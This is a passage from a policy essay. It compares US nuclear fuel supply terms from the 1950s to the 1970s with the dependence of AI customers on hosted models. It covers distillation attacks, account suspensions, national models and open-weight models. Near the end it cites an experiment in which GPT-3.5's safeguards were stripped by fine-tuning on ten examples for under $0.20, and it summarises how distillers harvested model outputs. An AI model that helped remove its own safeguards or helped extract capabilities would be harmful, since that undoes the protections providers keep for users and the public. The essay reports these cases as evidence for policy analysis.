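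Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimates that its new measures have cut the amount of data distillers harvest by 90 to 99 per cent. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the company describing this as a fall in extracted reasoning tokens, so the estimate may not cover ordinary answers. Anthropic also acknowledges it has not yet faced a highly sophisticated and persistent attempt to defeat all the new measures together.

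The company often closes the accounts within two hours of a campaign's start. At Alibaba's peak rate, a distiller could complete about 250,000 exchanges in that time, and the provider could not take them back. Distillers can also move to a less protected model. Zhipu gave up trying to extract cyber abilities from Claude Fable, Anthropic's best generally available model, and turned to an older Claude model and another American company's best model.

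All these measures depend on nobody stealing the weights. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) reports that American companies have invested heavily in protecting their weights against hackers and disloyal employees, but investment alone does not show that the protection would stop a determined government.

### Looking for an equivalent of the return clause

A provider could require customers to delete all saved answers when the contract ended. Most customers would lose what they had paid for and, as with licensed weights, no inspector could rule out a hidden copy. Deletion would also not affect a student model already trained on the answers. If the student's developer had published its weights, nobody could withdraw them, as *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out. Zhipu helped to write that framework.

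The abilities can then spread to other models. Thinking Machines, an American AI company, used data generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to train its Inkling model, according to Sequoia Capital's *America’s Open-Model Paradox*. If Kimi had learned from Claude, some of Claude's abilities may have reached Inkling without Thinking Machines breaking any agreement with Anthropic. When Japan mixed leased uranium with its own, the AEC could still calculate the American share, but nobody can do this for abilities that have passed through two models.

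A ban on training with the service's answers is closer to a consent right over reprocessing, because the user keeps the material and promises not to use it for a certain purpose. At Tarapur, inspectors could check whether the spent fuel was still in storage. An AI provider can monitor requests, but Tse and colleagues note that it can see little of what customers do with the answers.

Withholding the model's reasoning comes closest to a return clause, since it keeps a valuable by-product away from the user without depending on the user's cooperation. But it covers only part of the output, because the provider still has to deliver the answers, and a student model can learn from those too. It is also a greater burden on the user than returning fuel, since a company running an AI agent has good reasons to want the agent's reasoning, whereas a reactor operator usually wanted to get rid of spent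 fuel.

No AI term could therefore achieve everything the return clause does. A provider has to limit the number and detail of its answers in advance. Cutting off access afterwards can still deprive a distiller of newer and better answers. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

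## How recipients respond to dependence on a supplier

By April 1957, the State Department and AEC had told the National Security Council that India, and to a lesser degree Japan, were reluctant to become too dependent on the United States. These two and several other countries seemed to be planning their own sources of nuclear material, which would give them more freedom from American influence. France and West Germany had similar ambitions, although they were also very interested in reactors that used enriched uranium. India appeared determined to avoid safeguards.

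A country accepts a supplier's terms only while it prefers them to the alternatives. Countries signed agreements for cooperation because they wanted cheap enriched fuel. A country that could get fuel elsewhere, or do without enriched fuel, did not have to admit inspectors or return anything. A company that uses a hosted AI model can likewise escape the provider's rules by switching to another model.

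### Reactors that run on natural uranium

The simplest way for a country to avoid the American fuel terms was to use a reactor that ran on natural uranium instead of enriched fuel. These reactors used heavy water or very pure graphite, because ordinary water absorbs too many neutrons for natural uranium to work. The country could then use its own uranium or buy some from any country that mined it. After the Second World War, the United States secretly tried to gain control of all the world's usable uranium. It gave up partly because uranium was found in many more places than it had expected, according to *A history of non-proliferation efforts*, a study by the Swedish peace research institute SIPRI.

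These reactors also made far more plutonium. For the same heat, India's CIRUS reactor made more than forty times as much as Hafstad expected from a research reactor running on 20 per cent enriched fuel. Britain's first atomic bomb, exploded in 1952, used plutonium from graphite reactors running on natural uranium. A country that chose such a reactor to escape American inspection could therefore end up with much more bomb material and nobody checking it.

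Natural uranium did not make a country fully independent. India needed a Canadian design and American heavy water for CIRUS, though it did not have to keep going back for heavy water as it would have for enriched fuel. By 1957 Canada had also told governments that wanted its uranium that it intended to require safeguards, and Britain had put similar terms into draft agreements with West Germany and Japan.

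Most countries preferred enriched fuel anyway. In a 1975 report, GAO expected more than 90 per cent of the world's power reactors to depend on it during that decade. Cheap American fuel also discouraged competitors. In the 1950s France pressed its neighbours to build a joint European enrichment plant. The project stalled after the United States, which had spare capacity, offered Western Europe plenty of enriched uranium at a low price. The United States had also objected when Britain considered helping France build a plant.

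France built a uranium enrichment plant by itself at Pierrelatte and put it into operation between 1964 and 1967. It wanted highly enriched uranium for its weapons, which American reactor fuel could not provide. Low prices could therefore keep customers who mainly cared about cost, but had little effect on a government that wanted an independent supply for military reasons.

### The contract halt of 1974

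In May 1973, when the United States still had little competition in enrichment, the AEC began requiring customers to sign contracts eight years before first delivery and commit to at least ten years of supply. Customers who needed their first fuel between July 1978 and June 1982 had until 30 June 1974 to sign.

In March 1974 the AEC's office in Brussels reported little interest from European power companies, partly because they wanted to be free to order from Urenco and Eurodif, two European groups that were firming up plans for enrichment plants. At the end of May the office expected requests for only seven reactors, but by the deadline it had requests for 33. GAO could not fully explain the increase. Two likely reasons were that Urenco had fallen behind schedule and that the oil crisis had led France to plan more reactors than its share of Eurodif's output could supply.

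The AEC could not meet this demand. It estimated that its three plants could support at most 320,000 megawatts of nuclear capacity. It had already signed contracts for 273,000 megawatts and had requests for another 91,000, which together exceeded the limit by 44,000. On 9 June 1974 it stopped signing long-term contracts, except those President Nixon had promised to Egypt, Israel and Iran.

In August the AEC offered standard contracts for all 15 outstanding American requests and for 33 of the 78 foreign ones. The other 45 foreign contracts would take effect only if American regulators approved the use of recycled plutonium as reactor fuel. Nixon promised that these customers would get their fuel in any case. The AEC then announced that it would sign no more long-term contracts for the output of its existing plants. It expected private companies to build the next plant, but none had firmly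 committed to it.

The AEC had also departed from its rule of first come, first served, which would have given Japan 25 standard contracts and Western Europe only one. The AEC moved five of Japan's contracts to France, West Germany and Spain. This was arguably fairer, but it showed customers that their place in the queue depended partly on diplomacy.

The halt came from a shortage of capacity and a wish to have private industry pay for more, not from any customer breaking an agreement. But a foreign power company that could not get a contract had the same problem whatever the reason. The American promise of fuel had also weakened before the halt. Customers could once treat the quantities in their agreements for cooperation as a commitment to supply. In April 1974 the AEC's general manager, John Erlewine, testified that new agreements no longer implied such a commitment and that only supply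 contracts counted, according to the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *AEC Omnibus Legislation* (1974).

### Urenco and Eurodif

Both European groups formed before the halt. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands announced in late 1968 that they would develop centrifuges together. They signed the Treaty of Almelo on 4 March 1970, and it took effect in July 1971 (UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Collaboration in the Development and Exploitation of the Gas Centrifuge Process* (1971)). Eurodif, led by France, became a company in 1973 and decided the next year to build a large plant at Tricastin in southern France.

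Europeans were also considering expansion before June 1974. That February, a British minister told Parliament that the three Urenco governments had invited France to discuss coordinating new capacity (Hansard (1974)). In April, Erlewine told Congress to expect "sharp competition" from both groups and guessed that the United States might keep about half of the Euratom market.

The halt mattered most for customers who had not yet chosen a supplier. In December 1974 the US State Department's *Report Prepared by an Ad Hoc Interagency Study Group* warned that the "contracting gap" was giving foreign customers more reason to buy elsewhere or build their own plants. Reliability seemed to matter more to them than price. The report gave officials' impressions and did not count lost orders, but the European company Urenco and its sister company evidently saw the same opportunity. Their brochure, now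 in the archive of the Laka Foundation, a Dutch documentation centre on nuclear energy, appealed to customers' concern about "uninterrupted supplies".

Engineers measure enrichment in separative work units, and a 1,000-megawatt reactor needs about 100,000 of them a year. According to the European Commission (2004), Eurodif's plant had a nominal capacity of 10.8 million units a year, enough for about 108 such reactors. The Carnegie Endowment (2013) reports that Urenco's capacity had reached 16.9 million by the end of 2012, and one of its four plants was in New Mexico. In 1974 the United States planned for a total of 27 million at its three plants.

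The halt probably sped up this growth, but it did not start it. Montange similarly wrote in 1986 that foreign competition may have been inevitable but that American policy had hastened it. Later American decisions also contributed. The 1978 Act imposed new conditions on existing agreements, and in 1979 NRC staff reported that Europeans saw American nuclear policy as "erratic, disruptive and restrictive".

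### South Africa loses its reactor fuel

South Africa mined a lot of uranium but could not enrich it when its American research reactor, SAFARI-1, started up in 1965. The reactor ran on American fuel enriched to about 93 per cent. Pabian (1995), in *South Africa's Nuclear Weapon Program*, recounts the South African complaint that the United States broke the supply contract in 1975 and kept the payment for a cancelled delivery until 1981. To save fuel, the operators cut the reactor's power from 20 megawatts to 5, which would make the fuel last about four times as long but held back their research.

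South Africa had begun to develop enrichment long before it lost this fuel. According to *Into the Cold War*, a history of the country's nuclear programme, South African scientists worked in the 1960s on both an enrichment process and a reactor that would use natural uranium. The government could not afford both. It chose enrichment because it wanted to sell its uranium at a higher price and feared that international opposition to apartheid would leave it without fuel. Construction of a pilot plant began in August 1971, and the first stages were running by late 1974, according to CNS, an American research centre on weapons proliferation. That year, the prime minister approved work on a nuclear explosive, officially for peaceful purposes.

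A second American refusal had clearer effects. In 1974 South Africa signed a contract for American enrichment for Koeberg, a planned power station near Cape Town. After the 1978 Act, the United States would not let the enriched uranium leave unless South Africa accepted inspections at all its nuclear sites, but still demanded payment for the enrichment. In 1984 the United States let South Africa sell the uranium, at a loss of about $30 million.

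Pabian argues that this refusal forced South Africa to build a larger enrichment plant and a fuel factory it would not otherwise have needed. The argument is more convincing for the factory than for the enrichment plant. The government had decided to build the larger plant in 1975, when it hoped to export 5 million separative work units a year. It cut the planned capacity to 300,000 units a year because it could not find foreign investors. That was still enough for Koeberg's two reactors, so the American refusal gave South Africa a good reason to finish a plant that had lost its commercial purpose.

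Koeberg still got its first fuel from abroad. In 1981 the United States agreed that France could make the fuel, provided the enriched uranium was not American, and South Africa bought some enriched uranium through Switzerland and Belgium. The American refusal to supply uranium cost South Africa money but did not close the power station or stop the weapons programme, which produced six bombs before the government began dismantling them in 1990. Pabian attributes the decision to dismantle them largely to the end of the war in Angola and the collapse of the Soviet Union.

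The United States also lost most of its influence over South Africa's nuclear programme after 1976. Some American officials had foreseen this. In 1977 Andrew Young, the ambassador to the United Nations and a strong critic of apartheid, opposed ending all nuclear cooperation, arguing that distrust was a reason "to stay close to them". But South Africa was secretly working on a bomb while it still received American fuel, so staying close had not achieved much either.

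### Suspensions of hosted services

Some users of hosted services have already lost access because of nationality, ownership or politics. When OpenAI blocked developers in China in July 2024, Chinese companies, including Baidu and Zhipu, offered to help them switch to Chinese models. In September 2025, Anthropic extended its ban on users in China to any company majority-owned by companies from countries it does not serve. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore could therefore lose access even if it had never misused the service.

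Government users can lose access too. In September 2025 Microsoft withdrew some cloud storage and AI services from a unit of Israel's defence ministry. The Guardian had reported that the unit was using Microsoft's cloud for mass surveillance of Palestinians' phone calls, which Microsoft's terms did not allow. The newspaper also reported that the unit planned to move its data to Amazon.

India had a warning about depending on a foreign supplier in July 2025, when Microsoft suspended email and other office software for Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner. Microsoft did so after the European Union imposed sanctions on Nayara, in which the Russian company Rosneft has a large stake. Nayara objected that neither Indian nor American law required the suspension and went to court in Delhi. Microsoft restored the service within about two weeks. The case did not involve AI, but a provider could suspend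 a hosted model in the same way.

### National models and imported chips

Many governments are paying for their own AI. India approved a programme of about $1.25 billion in March 2024. By late 2025 it was offering start-ups and researchers more than 38,000 subsidised chips and had chosen a company, Sarvam AI, to build an Indian model. In February 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for very large AI computing centres. In August South Korea chose five teams to develop national models, and in September two Swiss universities and the country's supercomputing centre released Apertus, an open-weight model.

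As with Urenco, some of this work began before the restrictions that now seem to justify it. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have limited chip exports to both India and Switzerland, but India had approved its programme ten months earlier, and the Swiss project dates from 2023. The rule and the suspensions of 2025 gave these governments another argument for spending that had already begun. They also had other motives, such as better support for local languages and a share of the industry's profits.

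National models mostly run on American chips. In October 2025 Nvidia agreed to supply South Korea's government and companies with more than 260,000 chips. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, cites estimates that the United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputing performance and China about 15 per cent. A 2024 survey found public cloud data centres in only 39 countries, 30 of which had the chips AI needs.

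Like India with its heavy water, a country that runs its own model on imported chips is protected against a sudden cut-off but still depends on the supplier if it wants to expand.

### The spread of Chinese open-weight models

Downloading an open-weight model is much cheaper than training one. According to Dennis and colleagues, people in more than 150 countries have downloaded open models hundreds of millions of times. Users of open weights, like users of natural uranium, can avoid the leading supplier's terms if they accept lower performance and more work.

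The loss of performance from switching to an open-weight model is fairly small. As of December 2026, the best open-weight models, which are Chinese, are some months behind the best hosted ones. The leading American companies also have stronger models that they have not released. For translation or routine programming, a user who lost access to the best hosted model could do nearly as well with an open one. The gap matters more to someone trying to find software flaws before attackers do.

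Gomes argues that restricting access to AI may make the world less safe if users have no supervised alternative. They can move to open weights on their own machines, to foreign providers with less oversight, or to smuggled chips. In one American case, smugglers moved at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. Running a model locally has also become affordable. The cost of matching the answers of GPT-3.5, a 2022 OpenAI model, fell more than 280-fold in two years.

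This evidence shows that people get around restrictions, but not that restrictions increase overall danger. A limit could push a few users out of sight and still stop many others. Gomes argues more persuasively that a restriction does less harm if it comes with a better alternative, such as subsidised access to a monitored service. Cheap American fuel worked in much this way in the 1950s for customers who mainly wanted electricity.

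Fear of a cut-off cannot explain all the demand for open weights. American companies have little reason to fear that Anthropic or OpenAI will cut them off because of where they are based, yet they are choosing Chinese models too. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (The Record, 2026) covers a report on this trend that the Republican chairs of two House committees published on 20 November 2026. The chairs named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor as examples. The models are cheap, easy to customise and good enough for the work.

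The chairs called the trend a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years. They recommended keeping the models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models. A ban would be hard to extend abroad, so American open models would have to compete there on price and quality. But releasing a stronger American open model would also mean giving up the control that comes with hosting it.

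### Guarantees for dependent users

Suppliers have tried to make dependence more acceptable by promising not to abuse it. The remedies differ in who can still stop the supply:

| Remedy | What the user gains | Who can still stop the supply |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term fuel contract | A known price and quantity | The supplier's government, by changing the law |
| National fuel reserve | Time to find another supplier | Nobody, until the reserve runs out |
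| International fuel bank | A backup if supply stops for political reasons | Whoever must approve the release |
| Guaranteed access to hosted AI | Notice, and perhaps compensation | The provider or its government |
| Hosting on the user's soil | Local control of data and the building | The provider, by withholding the keys |
| Shared governance | A vote on who gets access | The other partners, unless the user has a veto |

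A long-term fuel contract is reliable only as long as the supplier's law allows delivery. In the 1978 Act, Congress promised a "reliable supply of nuclear fuel" to countries with acceptable non-proliferation policies. The same Act ended American supply to Koeberg and Tarapur, because Congress had changed its view of which policies were acceptable after the United States signed the contracts.

The National Academies' *International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Centers* describes a 2007 IAEA plan to keep countries supplied with nuclear fuel. A country would first try to buy fuel on the ordinary market. If its supplier cut it off for political reasons, other suppliers would step in, and if they also failed, it could draw on a fuel bank. The country would need to be in good standing with IAEA inspectors. The main supplier countries also discussed excluding any country that enriched uranium itself.

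Some members of the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of more than a hundred mostly developing countries, objected that a fuel bank would not free them from the suppliers. If Russia or the United States had to approve each release of the uranium it had pledged, it could refuse to sell fuel to a country and then refuse to release the bank's uranium to it as well. The bank would also hold uranium rather than finished fuel, because each type of reactor needs its own fuel elements, so a country would still have to find someone to make them.

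An AI equivalent could have the same three layers. A customer could first switch to another provider, then call on a group of providers that had promised to serve each other's stranded customers, and finally use a reserve model that an international body kept ready. The customer would have to adapt its software to the new model, as a reactor operator has to turn stored uranium into the right fuel. The reserve model would need regular replacement, since one that was excellent when stored might be mediocre two years later.

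A country can also protect itself by stockpiling. South Korea has kept enough fuel and enriched uranium to run its reactors for a year, which is affordable because fuel is a small part of the cost of nuclear electricity. A country can't stockpile an AI's answers in the same way, because it doesn't know in advance what it will need to ask. The closest substitute is to keep an open-weight model and enough chips to run it for essential services.

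Owning part of the supplier offers less protection than it seems to. Iran took a 10 per cent stake in Eurodif in 1975 but received no enrichment from it. Urenco's partners were much better protected because each government had a veto in the joint committee that oversaw the company, an enrichment plant on its own territory and access to the technology. If the partnership had broken up, each could probably have continued to enrich uranium by itself.

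For AI, a seat on the provider's board would be a weak guarantee of access if the weights and keys stayed in the provider's country. A copy of the weights would be a strong guarantee, but the provider could then no longer cut the recipient off. Hosting the model in the recipient's country is in between, since it can keep the service running if an undersea cable breaks but does not prevent a deliberate cut-off.

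The National Academies thought that fuel leasing with take-back might persuade more countries not to enrich uranium than a supply guarantee would. This is plausible because take-back relieves a country of its nuclear waste, a benefit it would want even if it trusted its supplier completely. A hosted AI service similarly saves a country the expense of buying chips and running data centres. Such benefits give users a reason to stay with a supplier whether or not they trust it.

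### The arguments over keeping a cut-off

Suppliers want to be able to cut off supply because their other controls are weak after delivery. The 1974 American study group argued that reliance on the United States for refuelling helped enforce safeguards. An AI provider has even less control over answers it has already sent than a fuel supplier has over delivered fuel, and it may discover a model's dangerous abilities only after releasing the model. A provider that had promised ten years of service without exceptions would have to keep serving a customer that was using the model to develop a weapon.

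A provider can also undo some damage that nobody can undo with open weights. Gomes cites an experiment in which researchers removed GPT-3.5's safeguards through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, using ten training examples and spending less than $0.20. OpenAI could delete the altered model because it was still on OpenAI's computers.

Users object that they can lose a service through no fault of their own. The power companies that could not get contracts in 1974 had not misused any fuel. Dennis and colleagues point out that leading AI countries may even welcome their customers' dependence. India had time to replace American fuel with French fuel at Tarapur, but a hospital that relied on a hosted model could lose it in the middle of a shift, which would harm patients who had no part in the decision.

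Limiting when a provider can cut off access would meet much of this objection. A provider could agree to suspend accounts only for listed kinds of misuse, give several months' notice in all other cases, and let an independent body hear appeals. It would still need to act at once in an emergency, so users would have to trust it not to call every dispute an emergency. It also could not promise to ignore its own government, which is the main worry for users in countries that may one day fall out with the United States.

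A supplier's threat to cut off access weakens as the alternatives improve. A country that loses the best hosted model but has its own chips can switch to an open model that is a few months behind. That would be a nuisance for most public services, but much more serious for those defending against attackers who still have the newest models.
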